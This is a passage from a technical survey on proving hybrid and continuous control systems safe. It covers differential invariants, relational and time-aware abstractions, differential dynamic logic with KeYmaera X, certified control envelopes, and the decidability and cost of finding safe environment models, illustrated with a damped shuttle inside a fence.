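A differential invariant is a condition that, once true, stays true as long as the plant follows its equations. In *A method for invariant generation for polynomial continuous systems*, Sogokon, Ghorbal and colleagues give a safety rule with the same three requirements as an inductive invariant, but with continuous motion in place of steps. In Hsieh's framework, each differential invariant I also supplies a clause for an environment model, "if I holds before the step, it holds after". Justifying this clause does not require computing a reachable set.

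Two tests can show that the equations preserve g ≤ 0:

- **At the edge.** Wherever g = 0, the derivative of g is strictly negative.
- **Everywhere.** The derivative of g is zero or negative at every state, so g never increases.

Combining them and accepting a zero derivative at the edge can give a wrong result. Suppose an object moves along a line at speed 1, with position x, and let g = x². The only state with g ≤ 0 is x = 0, where the derivative of g is 2x = 0. By the combined test, the object would stay at 0 forever, but it leaves at once. Sogokon and colleagues found this error in an earlier method for abstracting nonlinear systems. In their counterexample, two parabolas touch at a single point, and under the method an object that reaches this point can never leave it, although the object actually passes straight through.

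*Relational Abstractions For Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, by Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari, requires the strict inequality and a constraint qualification, which is that for every state x some vector z makes g(x) + ∇g(x)·z negative. At the edge of the set g is 0, so the gradient cannot vanish there, which rules out x². Linear functions and ellipsoids satisfy this condition. If several inequalities define the set, each one needs to be checked only at states where it holds with equality and the others also hold.

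A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, so the system is safe if B never becomes positive. A condition on dB/dt only where B = 0 can be hard to satisfy exactly, while requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere prevents B from rising even when it is far below 0. A compromise is to require dB/dt ≤ λB for some constant λ. B is then at most B(0)e^(λt) after time t, and since B(0) ≤ 0, it stays at or below 0. With a negative λ, B may rise while it is well below 0 but must slow down as it approaches 0. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) generalises this comparison and derives differential invariants and control barrier functions as special cases.

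### From an invariant to a discrete step

The clause "if I holds before, it holds after" says little about where in I the vehicle ends up. An environment model usually needs a relation between the state before a step and the state after it. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari obtain such a relation from an invariant by doubling the system. They put a frozen copy x of the starting state beside the moving state y:

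- dx/dt = 0
- dy/dt = f(y)

The two parts of the doubled system, x and y, start from the same state. Let R(x, y) be an invariant of this system that contains every pair (x, x). Any path of the plant from x₀ gives a path of the doubled system that starts at (x₀, x₀) and stays in R. So R holds between x₀ and every later state on the plant's path.

This relation, called a relational abstraction, can replace the differential equations. In a single discrete step, the model may go from x to any x′ for which R(x, x′) holds. The model's steps include every plant step, whatever its length, so the model passes the projection test. The command is constant during a step, so it can appear in R as another frozen variable. Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari compare R to a function summary in program analysis, which the analyst computes once and reuses at every call.

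To find R, they choose a form with unknown coefficients, such as a linear inequality in x and y. The derivative test then becomes a set of constraints on the coefficients, which a solver can work on. The drawback is that the doubled system has twice as many variables.

They tested the method on ten standard problems in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each cell steers the vehicle differently, and it must never enter one particular cell. They used k-induction, which assumes the property for several consecutive steps instead of one. They proved six of the problems safe, and a seventh after slightly shrinking its set of starting states. With the best choice of relations, each check took less than half a minute. On the larger problems, this was at least ten times faster than an earlier method based on reachable sets. For the other three problems, the relations were too loose, and the checker returned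 counterexamples that may be spurious.

### The damped vehicle's energy

The shuttle with inertia, which broke the original model, has a relation that we can find by hand. Let e = *pos* − *tgt* be its deviation from the target and v its velocity. Its equations are

- de/dt = v
- dv/dt = −ω²e − 2ζωv

Now consider E = ω²e² + v², which is twice the vehicle's energy per unit of mass if we picture it on a spring. Its derivative is

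dE/dt = 2ω²ev + 2v(−ω²e − 2ζωv) = −4ζωv².

This is never positive, so the energy never increases. It is zero whenever the vehicle is at rest, so the energy passes the test everywhere but fails the strict test at the edge. As a relation between the states before and after a step, the result is

ω²e′² + v′² ≤ ω²e² + v².

Dropping v′² and dividing by ω² gives a bound on position alone:

|*pos*′ − *tgt*| ≤ √((*pos* − *tgt*)² + v²/ω²).

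The bound holds for any starting speed and any step length. It also covers the motion that the old model excluded. With ω = 0.2, the vehicle passes 100 at 2.16 metres per second, and the controller changes its target to 0. The bound on its position is then √(100² + 10.8²) = 100.58, and the vehicle stops at 100.53.

Beyond the target, however, the bound is poor. If the vehicle starts from rest at 0 with the target at 100, the bound only limits it to within 100 metres of the target, so it could reach 200. That is an overshoot of 100%, when the true figure is 5%. The damping ratio ζ does not appear in the bound, so the bound must also hold for a vehicle without damping, which really would reach 200. The bound is therefore too weak to prove that the vehicle stays within a fence from −6 to 106.

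A sharper invariant has to use the damping. For ω = 0.2 and ζ = 0.69, a trip that starts from rest 100 metres away stays inside a set made of three pieces:

- Before the target, with y metres still to go, 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 + 0.24y − 0.0016y².
- Past the target and still moving outwards, with z metres of overshoot, v² + 0.432vz + 0.144z² ≤ 16.
- After that, 0.04e² + v² ≤ 4.45.

Each piece needs its own derivative test. On the first curve, the difference between v and the curve changes at the rate

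0.04y − (4 + 0.24y − 0.0016y²)(0.036 + 0.0032y),

which is negative for every y from 0 to 100, so the vehicle cannot cross the curve. It therefore passes its target at no more than 4 metres per second and enters the second piece. The expression there never increases while the vehicle moves outwards, so the vehicle stops at most 4/√0.144, or about 10.5 metres, past the target. From then on the energy keeps it within that distance.

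Three polynomial inequalities have reduced the bound on overshoot from 100 metres to 10.5. The equations are linear, so the same shape, scaled up or down, works for a trip of any length. The bound is still too loose to rule out reaching the fence at 106 metres. More pieces would tighten it, but keeping track of time gives a better relation.

### What time adds

A relation that ignores time cannot express that two variables change together. Mover, Cimatti and colleagues (2013), in *Time-Aware Relational Abstractions for Hybrid Systems*, illustrate this with two variables that do not influence each other:

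- dx/dt = −2x, starting between −1 and 0.9
- dy/dt = 0.5 − y, starting at 1.1 or more

The variable x must stay below y. It does, because x shrinks towards 0 faster than y falls towards 0.5. The relation without time requires only that x moves towards 0 and y towards 0.5, by any amount, so it allows x to stay at 0.9 while y drops to 0.6. Mover and colleagues add a clock and relate each variable to the time elapsed. If y has had time to fall to 0.6, x has had the same time to shrink, so the new relation excludes the spurious step.

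For the damped vehicle, the useful quantity is the amplitude

A = √(ω²e² + 2ζωev + v²),

which satisfies dA/dt = −ζωA. Without a clock, this tells us only that A does not increase. A vehicle that starts from rest 100 metres away could then be up to 138 metres from its target, which is worse than the energy bound. With a clock, we also know how far A has fallen. The vehicle's oscillation has a phase that advances at the steady rate ω√(1 − ζ²), which makes one full turn in 43.4 seconds. Between its start and its furthest point past the target, the vehicle completes exactly half a turn. This takes 21.7 seconds, during which A falls to 5% of its initial value. The vehicle is at rest at both moments, and A is then ω times its distance from the target, so it overshoots by 5%.

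This is the true figure, and it is small enough for the fence. A trip that starts from rest at −6 and heads for 100 ends at most 5.3 metres past its target.

The exact relation contains exponentials and angles, so Mover and colleagues replace it with a piecewise-linear approximation that a solver can handle. They find the phase only to within an eighth of a turn, by comparing the signs and sizes of two linear expressions. For the damped vehicle, this would show only that at least three-eighths of a turn had passed, rather than half. The bound on overshoot would then be 10.6%, and the linear approximations of the amplitude would loosen it further. Dividing the phase more finely would tighten the bound but give the solver more cases to examine.

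Their main experiment also concerns a mass on a damped spring, with several controllers that push it towards a set position. The mass must stay within 10% of that position after 0.5 time units. Relations without time could not prove this for any controller. The time-aware relations proved it for those that meet the requirement, once the team used enough line segments to approximate the logarithm.

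### A logic for machine-checked proofs

Proofs like these involve a lot of algebra, and a sign error in one derivative can make an unsafe vehicle look safe. Differential dynamic logic (dL) lets a computer check every step. Platzer explains in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements* that the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements the logic's proof techniques.

The central construct of dL is the formula [α]P, which means that P holds after every possible run of the program α. Programs can contain differential equations as well as ordinary assignments and tests. In this logic, the safety of a controller and its plant has the form

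Init → [(ctrl; plant)*] Safe,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". For a plant with control period ΔT, the second program is

{dx/dt = f(x, c), ds/dt = 1 & s ≤ ΔT}.

The variable s is a clock that the controller resets, and the condition after "&" forces the motion to stop before s exceeds ΔT. The motion may also stop earlier, so the formula covers every moment of the period, as Hsieh's transition relation does.

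KeYmaera X breaks such a formula down with a fixed set of rules. One rule splits the repetition into the obligations of an inductive invariant, and others handle assignments and choices. It can apply the derivative tests to the differential equations. For instance, to prove that the damped vehicle's energy never increases, it differentiates the energy and then only has to show by ordinary algebra that −4ζωv² ≤ 0.

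The guarantee depends on the prover, so its developers keep its trusted core small. Automated search methods can be arbitrarily complicated because this core checks whatever they produce. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, also verified KeYmaera X in a second theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL. People still do much of the work of finding proofs. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which concerns open-source driving software, the automatic derivative test settled most parts of the invariant, but only after the team split the proof into enough cases.

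### Certifying a computed control envelope

Numerical tools find invariants for systems where a person would struggle to, but they round their arithmetic, and most of their code is unverified. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, Hellwig, Schäfer and three colleagues let a reachability tool compute the answer and then prove in dL that it is correct, so nobody has to trust the tool.

The tool computes a control envelope, which lists the commands that are allowed in each state. Any controller that chooses from this list is safe, so engineers can change how the vehicle drives without repeating the proof. Along with the envelope comes a set S of states that meets three conditions:

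1. **One-step invariance.** If the plant starts in S and receives an allowed command, it is in S again after exactly one control period.
2. **One-step safety.** During that period it never leaves the safe states.
3. **Admissibility.** Every allowed command is one that the motors or brakes can carry out.

As in the alternative check for controllers on a fixed schedule, the plant may leave S in the middle of a period. The paper proves in dL that the first two conditions imply safety for an unlimited number of periods. This leaves two checks for each plant, one on the motion and one on the shapes of the sets.

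The pipeline describes the motion with a Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial in time and the starting state plus an error interval. A derivative test proves that the plant stays within this interval of the polynomial. Whenever the error is inside the interval, the plant's true rate of change minus the polynomial's must lie strictly between the rates at which the interval's two ends move.

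The second check is whether one zonotope lies inside another. Let the first consist of all points c + Gλ and the second of all points b + Hμ, where every entry of λ and μ is between −1 and 1. The first lies inside the second if for every λ there is a μ such that c + Gλ = b + Hμ. This condition is a formula of real arithmetic, and KeYmaera X has a general procedure for such formulas. But the procedure's running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables, and a typical envelope has ten to twenty columns in its matrix, each of which adds a variable.

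A witness avoids the search. It consists of a matrix Γ (capital gamma) and a vector β (beta) with

HΓ = G and b − c = Hβ,

such that in every row the absolute values of the entries of Γ and β add up to at most 1. Substituting these equations gives

c + Gλ = b + H(Γλ − β).

Every entry of Γλ − β is between −1 and 1, so the point is in the second zonotope. For example, in one dimension, the interval from −1 to 3 has c = 1 and G = 2, and the interval from −4 to 4 has b = 0 and H = 4. The witness is Γ = ½ and β = −¼, and their absolute values add up to ¾.

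A standard optimisation program finds Γ and β quickly, but with rounding errors, so HΓ is not exactly G. Exact arithmetic would be orders of magnitude slower. The paper therefore proves a relaxed version of the rule, which allows a small error in HΓ if the row sums are correspondingly further below 1. The prover only has to check a few inequalities between fractions, regardless of how the program found the numbers.

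The paper applies the pipeline to two plants, each with two state variables and a control period of 0.1. One is a 1-kilogram mass pushed along a line by a force of at most 1 newton. Its position must stay within 1 metre and its speed within 1 metre per second. The other is a nonlinear model of airflow and pressure in a jet engine. For both plants, the team computed S and proved the Taylor model. They then confirmed from a plot that the sets fit inside one another, although their witness rule could have proved it. They report no running times for the certification.

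The numerical and logical models also treat disturbances differently. The numerical part allows disturbances that can change the mass's speed by 0.01 metres per second within a period. The plant in the logical part has no disturbances, and its Taylor model limits the error in speed to a ten-millionth of a metre per second, so the certificate covers only undisturbed motion. In slides from November 2025, the team calls the pipeline a proof of concept and lists larger systems and automatic transfer between the tool and the prover as future work.

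*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) automates a similar transfer. An untrusted program turns a certificate from a reachability computation into a complete dL proof, which KeYmaera X checks. The test problems include the seven-variable enzyme model from the yearly tool competition, with a time horizon of 20 units.

### Which invariants are certain to have a proof

A prover can fail because the claim is false or because it has not found the right argument. Platzer and Qian removed this uncertainty for robust problems with polynomial equations, bounded sets and a time limit. In their definition, motion from a set I is robustly safe for a set S up to time T if two conditions hold:

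- Every state in I is also in S.
- From every state in I or on its edge, the plant is strictly inside S at all times after 0 and up to T.

They illustrate the definition with a cart whose position x must stay between −2 and 2. A controller chooses a speed between −1 and 1 at least every half second, and it turns the cart back at full speed if x ≥ 1 or x ≤ −1. The interval from −2 to 2 is an inductive invariant, but the differential equation alone does not preserve it. A cart at 0.9 moving at speed 1 would pass 2 after 1.1 seconds if the controller did not intervene.

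At −2 the cart starts on the edge of the safe set and moves inwards, so a numerical method has no margin for error at the start. The proof therefore divides the period in two. For a short initial time, it uses exact algebra to show that the cart moves away from the edge at least as fast as some power of t. After that, the cart is far enough from the edge for a sufficiently accurate numerical approximation to complete the proof.

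The damped vehicle's energy set also meets the definition. If the vehicle starts at rest on the edge of the set, its energy still falls, though very slowly at first, in proportion to t³. Without damping, the energy would stay constant and the vehicle would move along the edge forever, which is safe but not robust.

The definition also excludes a vehicle parked on the edge. If the inertia-free shuttle may receive a target exactly on the fence line, it can reach that target and stay there, never moving into the interior. Proofs can still exist in excluded cases, and the undamped energy set has an easy one, but this theorem does not guarantee them. Engineers can often avoid the problem by keeping targets slightly inside the fence.

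A vehicle can be robustly safe by Platzer and Qian's definition and still become unsafe if its equations are slightly wrong. They consider an object that starts at rest at x = 0, accelerates at 1 and must keep x ≥ 0, like a car pulling away from a wall behind its bumper. This object meets their definition, but if the true velocity is lower than the model's by any constant amount, however small, the car first rolls back into the wall. A stricter definition that required safety under a small constant error in the equations would reject this example.

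## What it costs to find a safe abstraction

Reachable sets and differential invariants both give environment models that cover the plant, but such a model may be too loose to preserve the invariant. Hsieh treats finding a model that does both as a synthesis problem. The engineers already have the plant, the controller, an inductive invariant Inv and an auxiliary predicate Aux. They need an environment model that is an abstraction of the plant and is safe, meaning that no step from a state in Inv that satisfies Aux leaves Inv. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, as in the earlier examples of the shuttle that never moves, which is safe, and the shuttle that can jump anywhere, which is an abstraction.

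### The loosest safe model

Hsieh remarks that this problem is in general as difficult as verifying the autonomous system, but does not derive the claim. The derivation needs only one model, which allows a step exactly when the step obeys

Inv ∧ Aux ⇒ Inv′.

For the shuttle with the fence from −6 to 106, this is the single rule that if the shuttle is inside the fence and its target is 0 or 100, it is still inside the fence after the step. It may jump from one end of the fence to the other, and if it starts outside the fence or has another target, it may go anywhere. When Inv refers to the controller's mode, which the environment has no access to, a step must be harmless in every mode possible under the current command.

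This model is safe by definition. It is also the loosest safe model, because every step it forbids leads out of Inv. A safe abstraction must therefore allow at least the steps of the plant and at most the steps of this model, which leaves two cases:

- If the plant preserves Inv, all its steps obey the rule, and the loosest safe model is itself a safe abstraction.
- If some plant step leaves Inv from a state that satisfies Aux, an abstraction has to allow that step and a safe model has to forbid it, so no safe abstraction exists.

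A safe abstraction therefore exists if and only if the plant preserves Inv, at least when the model's variables are among the plant's, as the projection test requires. This condition is the environment step of the safety proof with the plant in place of the model. The other three proof obligations don't involve the plant's motion. So deciding whether the synthesis problem has a solution is the same task as finishing the safety proof without an abstraction.

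The equivalence also shows when more searching is pointless. The shuttle with inertia has no safe abstraction if the invariant restricts only its position. Similarly, if Hsieh's simulated drone actually leaves its fence, a more precise reachability tool can only confirm that.

### What the extra model is for

The loosest safe model takes no effort to write down, but proving that it covers the plant takes all the effort that the engineers hoped to save. A model between the loosest safe one and the plant itself splits the proof into two parts. First, a reachability tool or a derivative test can show that every step of the plant is also a step of the model, and this part doesn't involve the fence or the controller. An SMT solver can then show that the model's steps preserve Inv without having to handle differential equations.

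In *Invariants for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems*, Almagor, Kelmendi and colleagues (2020) describe the same situation for sets of states. They want a set that contains a system's whole path and none of its error states. If the system is safe, the path itself qualifies, and so does the set of all non-error states, but neither makes verification easier. They therefore look for a set in between whose form is simple enough that both conditions can be checked.

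A model in the middle is also reusable. Suppose the site's owners move the fence in to −5.5 and 105.5. The loosest safe model for the old fence allows the shuttle to jump to 106, so it can't show that the shuttle stays inside the new one. The model with a 5% overshoot limit still works, and nobody has to analyse the vehicle's physics again. The longest possible trip is now 105.5 units, so the shuttle overshoots by at most 5.275 and stays inside the fence.

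### Weakest assumptions in software verification

Programmers face a similar problem when they verify one component of a larger program. A component's weakest assumption is the least restrictive environment in which it still works correctly. If the component has finitely many states, a tool can compute this assumption by exploring them all, although the result may be exponentially larger than the component. Seshia lists environment assumptions, along with invariants, among the inputs that someone has to synthesise.

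Hsieh's environment models restrict single steps, whereas a weakest assumption restricts whole histories. As a result, there may be no loosest safe model unless an invariant is fixed. For example, one environment might let the shuttle drive from 0 to 50 and then hold it there. Another might hold the shuttle at 0 but allow a jump from 50 to 1,000, which never happens because the shuttle never reaches 50. Both environments are safe, but a model that allows the steps of both lets the shuttle drive to 50 and then jump through the fence.

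A weakest assumption avoids this by tracking history, so it allows the history that ends at 50 and forbids the one that continues to 1,000. Fixing the invariant also avoids the problem. If Inv contains 50, the loosest safe model forbids the jump, and if Inv contains 0 but not 50, it forbids the drive from 0 to 50.

Seshia notes that synthesis usually has higher complexity than verification for the same kind of system. For example, engineers routinely check whether two circuits are equivalent, but building a circuit from a given set of components belongs to a harder complexity class and is practical only in very limited cases. Here, once the invariant Inv is fixed, synthesis is no harder than verification, because the candidate can be written down immediately.

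### Plants that switch between modes

The difficulty of checking that a plant preserves Inv depends on the kind of plant. The most discouraging results concern hybrid automata, which have a finite number of modes, each with its own equations of motion, and rules for switching between them. Doyen and colleagues survey which classes of hybrid automata have decidable safety, meaning that some algorithm can always correctly determine whether an automaton in the class is safe.

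| Class | How the variables change | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | all are clocks that run at rate 1 | yes |
| Initialised rectangular automata | each rate stays in a fixed interval per mode, and a variable gets a fresh value whenever its interval changes | yes |
| Stopwatch automata | clocks that a mode can pause | no |
| Rectangular automata | each rate stays in a fixed interval per mode | no |

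Even when a system's only continuous variables are clocks that can be paused, no algorithm can always decide whether the system can reach a given state. The usual proof, as *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (Blanc, 2026) explains, embeds any program in a dynamical system so that the system reaches a certain state exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide which programs halt.

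Hsieh cites undecidability as the reason reachability tools over-approximate. The proofs need unlimited switching between modes, but the command stays constant during a control period, so these particular results apply to a single period only if the plant has modes of its own. A car with an automatic gearbox or anti-lock brakes does switch modes within a period. Doyen and colleagues report that even safety within a fixed time is undecidable for rectangular automata in general, though it becomes decidable if no variable ever changes direction.

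### Computing the motion to many digits

A plant without modes can be expensive too. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, studied a single variable h that starts at 0 and follows

dh/dt = g(t, h)

for one unit of time. The function g satisfies a Lipschitz condition in h, and a program can compute it to n binary digits in a time that is polynomial in n. It was already known that the solution needs only a polynomial amount of memory, because Euler's method, which follows the equation in tiny straight steps, needs no more than that. Kawamura proved that the solution can be as hard to compute as any problem solvable with polynomial memory. Such problems are called PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that they cannot be solved in polynomial time.

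The proof encodes a computation in the digits of h. The Lipschitz condition limits how strongly h affects its own rate of change, so each digit can affect only much later digits in the next moment. Kawamura showed that a computation with this restriction is still powerful enough for the proof. The feedback is essential because, if g depends only on t, solving the equation is ordinary integration, which is only as hard as counting the solutions of a problem whose solutions are easy to check.

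This theorem rules out a fast method that works for all such equations, but it is weak evidence that the equations for vehicles are hard to solve. The computing time grows with the number of digits, and 20 binary digits are enough to locate a shuttle on a 100-metre track to a tenth of a millimetre. Kawamura's g is also artificial, because it divides the time interval into infinitely many pieces, one for every possible input to the hidden computation. For a fixed equation with a polynomial on the right-hand side, power series give the digits in polynomial time.

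### Deciding whether a polynomial plant preserves a set

If the equations and the invariant consist of polynomials, engineers don't have to compute the motion. In *Computing Semi-algebraic Invariants for Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, Liu, Zhan and Zhao (2011) proved that an algorithm can always decide whether polynomial differential equations preserve a set described by polynomial inequalities.

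The derivative test at the edge is inconclusive when the derivative is zero. For a set g ≤ 0, the algorithm improves on this test by taking successive derivatives of g along the motion until it finds one that isn't zero. If that derivative is negative, the motion turns inwards, and if it is positive, the motion leaves the set. If all the derivatives are zero, the motion runs along the edge.

The damped vehicle's energy shows why this is necessary. When the vehicle is at rest a distance e from its target, the first and second derivatives of the energy are both zero. The third is −8ζω⁵e², which is negative, so the vehicle moves inwards and the algorithm accepts the set.

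The algorithm needs only finitely many derivatives. Each derivative is a polynomial, and once one of them is a combination of the earlier ones, with polynomials as coefficients, so are all that follow. The later derivatives are then zero wherever the earlier ones are all zero, so the algorithm can stop. Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm always reaches a derivative that is a combination of the earlier ones.

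This result answers the existence question exactly for the many controllers whose Aux restricts only the command and the controller's memory, as it does for the shuttle. If the plant preserves Inv for one control period, it ends the period in Inv with the same command and Aux still holds, so it also preserves Inv for the next period and every later one. Preserving Inv for one period is therefore equivalent to preserving it forever, which is the property the algorithm decides.

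The argument fails if Aux links the command to a measurement. For example, Platzer and Qian's cart may carry on at 0.9 and be well past 1 by the end of the period, still following a command that the controller would no longer issue. The control period then matters, and the proof needs either another invariant that includes a clock or their method for robust problems.

The question is decidable, but answering it can take far too long. The last step is to check a formula about real numbers. The general procedure for this is quantifier elimination, which rewrites a formula as an equivalent one without "for all" or "there is". In the worst case, its running time grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 16 for two variables, 65,536 for four and about 18 billion billion for six. The formula here contains only "for all", and in theory such formulas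 can be checked in singly exponential time.

### Ten cells per variable

Reachability tools can handle non-polynomial plants, but they also need much more computation as the number of variables grows. The simplest way to cover everything that Inv and Aux allow is to arrange the guards in a grid. With ten cells per variable, a plant with n variables needs 10ⁿ guards, and each guard needs its own reachable set. The table assumes one second to compute each set and an invariant that limits every variable to a range.

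| Variables | Guards | Computing time | Share of cells at the edge of the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 seconds | 20% |
| 2 | 100 | under 2 minutes | 36% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 17 minutes | 49% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 12 days | 74% |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 317 years | 89% |

Even a car on flat ground with a target point needs six variables: two coordinates, a heading and a speed for the car, and two coordinates for the target. The cells are also coarse, since a tenth of the shuttle's fence is about 11 metres. Halving their width in every direction multiplies the number of guards for six variables by 64.

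The last column matters because a natural way to save work is to use large cells in the middle of the invariant and small ones near the edge, where the tool's error can push a set outside. The shuttle's three pieces for the target 100 follow this pattern, with widths of 86, 21 and 5. In one dimension, only the two end cells touch the edge. In six dimensions, a cell touches the edge if it is at either end in any direction. With ten cells per direction, only 8⁶ cells, or about 262,000 out of a million, avoid the edge. Most of the invariant is therefore close to its edge, and uneven cells save much less work than in one dimension.

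Symmetry helps more, because shifts and rotations reduce the car's six variables to three: its speed, the distance to the target and the target's relative direction. This cuts the number of reachable sets from a million to a thousand, and the time to compute them from 12 days to 17 minutes. With several vehicles, both halves of the proof grow, because the plant has more variables and the controller's proof has to cover the different orders in which the vehicles act.

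Dividing the states into a grid of cells can take a lot of computation even if the plant is simple. For the damped vehicle, one inequality about its energy holds for every position, speed and target, so no grid is needed. But someone has to find that inequality, while a grid needs only computing time.

### Plants that touch the edge

More computing time does not always help. Suppose the damped shuttle makes a 100-metre trip from rest and must not go beyond 105 metres. With a damping ratio of exactly 0.69, it turns back at about 105.004 metres, which is 4 millimetres over the limit. A tool with an error of a centimetre cannot distinguish it from a slightly better damped shuttle that turns back at 104.996 metres, but a tool with an error of a millimetre can.

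For some damping ratio just above 0.69, the vehicle turns back at exactly 105, which is allowed. However small the tool's error is, there is an unsafe vehicle whose path differs from the safe vehicle's by less than that error. A sound tool must not approve the unsafe vehicle, and since it gets the same information about both, it cannot approve the safe one either. This applies to any method that uses only approximations of the motion, so better approximations can shrink the set of undecided cases but never empty it.

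*On the Skolem Problem for Continuous Linear Dynamical Systems* (Chonev, Ouaknine and Worrell, 2015) shows where a numerical search fails to reach an answer. Let f(t) be the signed distance to a boundary at time t. The search computes an upper and a lower bound on f that are at most δ apart.

1. If the lower bound is positive throughout, or the upper bound is negative throughout, f is never zero.
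2. If the upper bound is negative at one time and the lower bound is positive at another, f crosses zero somewhere in between.
3. Otherwise the search starts again with a smaller δ.

Suppose f is not zero at either end of the time interval. The search then ends if f never reaches zero, or if its slope is non-zero wherever it does. If f touches zero and turns back (a tangential zero), the search never ends. This happens with the shuttle that turns back at exactly 105, because its velocity is zero when it touches the boundary.

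Finding tangential zeros, where a function touches zero without crossing it, is at least as hard as finding zeros in general. *The Continuous Skolem-Pisot Problem* (2008) points out that squaring a function makes it non-negative and all its zeros tangential, so an algorithm for tangential zeros would find all the others too. In a real vehicle with imperfectly known damping, however, a tangential zero would be a freak coincidence. In discrete time, the same question over a limited number of steps is easy, because one can compute every value.

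For linear plants, exact algebra may avoid this problem. Chonev and colleagues factorise f into parts whose zeros a numerical search can detect. For example, 2 + 2cos t touches zero without crossing it, but it factors into 1 + e^(it) and 1 + e^(−it), which are each easier to analyse. Their proof that this works for every linear plant over a limited time depends on Schanuel's conjecture, which says roughly that exponentials have no algebraic relationships beyond the expected ones. They also have no bound on how many digits the search will need. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (2026) still used the conjecture as an unproved assumption in October 2026.

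Ruling out tangential zeros makes the problem easy over a bounded interval, but the problem would remain hard over unlimited time. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Continuous Time Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (2020) notes that an algorithm for the remaining unlimited-time cases would settle difficult questions about how well fractions can approximate certain numbers. An inductive invariant therefore has another advantage, since it reduces the plant's part of the proof to one control period, which is a bounded interval.

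Engineers can usually avoid the edge by leaving a margin. Blanc describes a general form of this idea for systems that move in steps. Suppose each step may be disturbed by less than ε. A system is robust if every state it can reach for all positive ε, however small, is also reachable with no disturbance. Reachability is then decidable, because two searches can run side by side. One looks for a path to the target, and the other looks for an ε small enough that the disturbed system cannot reach the target. Robustness guarantees that one of them succeeds.

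If the required ε shrinks no faster than 2^(−p(n)), where p is a polynomial and n is the size of the input, polynomial memory is enough, under mild conditions on the system. Blanc proved that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so it is still hard even though the margin makes it solvable. However, Doyen and colleagues report that problems that are undecidable for rectangular automata mostly remain undecidable when the model allows for small errors.

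### When the invariant is missing too

All of this assumes that Inv is given. If the engineers also have to find it, the plant can preserve any safe set that contains the starting states, rather than one particular set. Such a set exists whenever the controller is safe with the plant, because the reachable states form one, but the model must keep enough variables to describe it. For example, the braking car was safe, but the model without its speed had no usable invariant. The problem is now equivalent to the original safety question over unlimited time, which is undecidable for general plants.

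The search also has no natural starting point. Each invariant has its own loosest safe model, so when a check fails, it may be unclear whether to change the invariant or the model. There may also be no smallest invariant to aim for. *O-Minimal Invariants for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems* (2018) shows that even discrete-time linear systems do not always have one within the broad class of sets it considers.

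Linear plants are among the best understood continuous-time plants. Almagor and colleagues study dx/dt = Ax from a single known starting point, with error states described by polynomial inequalities. They look for invariants whose formulas may contain exponentials, and sines and cosines over a limited range. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, an algorithm can decide whether such an invariant exists and construct one if it does.

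The damped shuttle's trip from 0 to 100 illustrates the construction, with everything beyond 106 as the error states. The vehicle's amplitude shrinks steadily while its phase cycles. If we ignore the phase, we get the invariant that the amplitude never exceeds its initial value, but this allows the vehicle to go up to 138 metres beyond the target, as before. After 25 seconds, the amplitude has fallen to about 3% of its initial value, and the set defined by this smaller bound extends only 4.4 metres beyond the target. The exact path for the first 25 seconds, together with this smaller set, is an invariant that avoids the error states.

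The unconditional result is weaker because the path, unlike the smaller set, has no polynomial description. Without the conjecture, Almagor and colleagues can still decide whether some invariant contains all but an initial part of the path, but such an invariant proves only that the system does not enter the error states again and again. Verifying a real vehicle also requires an invariant that covers a whole region of starting states and a controller that changes the command.

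Even in this simple setting, when Almagor and colleagues wrote, nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide if a linear system's path ever enters a given half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A closely related problem in discrete time, the Skolem problem, asks whether a sequence defined by a linear recurrence, like the Fibonacci numbers, ever contains zero. It was still open in September 2026, according to *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026).

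For nonlinear plants, the usual approach is to fix the form of the invariant and search for its coefficients. Seshia calls this kind of restriction a structure hypothesis. Liu and colleagues use a polynomial with unknown coefficients and apply quantifier elimination to find the exact conditions the coefficients must satisfy. This method finds an invariant if one of the chosen form exists, but a negative result does not rule out invariants of other forms.

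The number of coefficients makes this slow. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)! / (n! d!) of them, which is 6 for a quadratic in two variables, 28 for a quadratic in six and 210 for a polynomial of degree four in six. Each coefficient is an extra variable in a procedure whose running time is already doubly exponential. In one of their examples, Liu and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using a quadratic with a single unknown, a·y(x − y), though choosing that form required the kind of insight that the method was supposed to replace. The procedure returns a ≤ 0, and they pick a = −1.

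Sogokon and colleagues consider such templates impractical for this reason and use no unknown coefficients. They choose several polynomials and divide the state space by whether each is negative, zero or positive. They then use Liu and colleagues' algorithm to decide exactly which neighbouring regions the plant can move between. The regions the plant can reach from the starting states form an invariant.

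The number of regions in this method can also grow exponentially, up to 3^m for m polynomials, so the team uses proof rules to discard polynomials that are no longer needed. In one example with seven polynomials, and so up to 2,187 regions, the method found an invariant in under two minutes. It solved 59 of 100 safety problems, most with two or three variables and none with more than five. The team found that choosing good polynomials was difficult and that the real arithmetic required a lot of computation.

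## Composing abstractions for many vehicles

A grid of guards becomes impractically large when several vehicles share a space. A car and its target have six variables, so ten cells per variable require a million reachable sets. Ten cars, each with its own target, have sixty variables, so a single grid would need 10⁶⁰ sets. If engineers can analyse each car separately, they need only ten million sets, or one million if the cars are identical.

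### What vehicles may share

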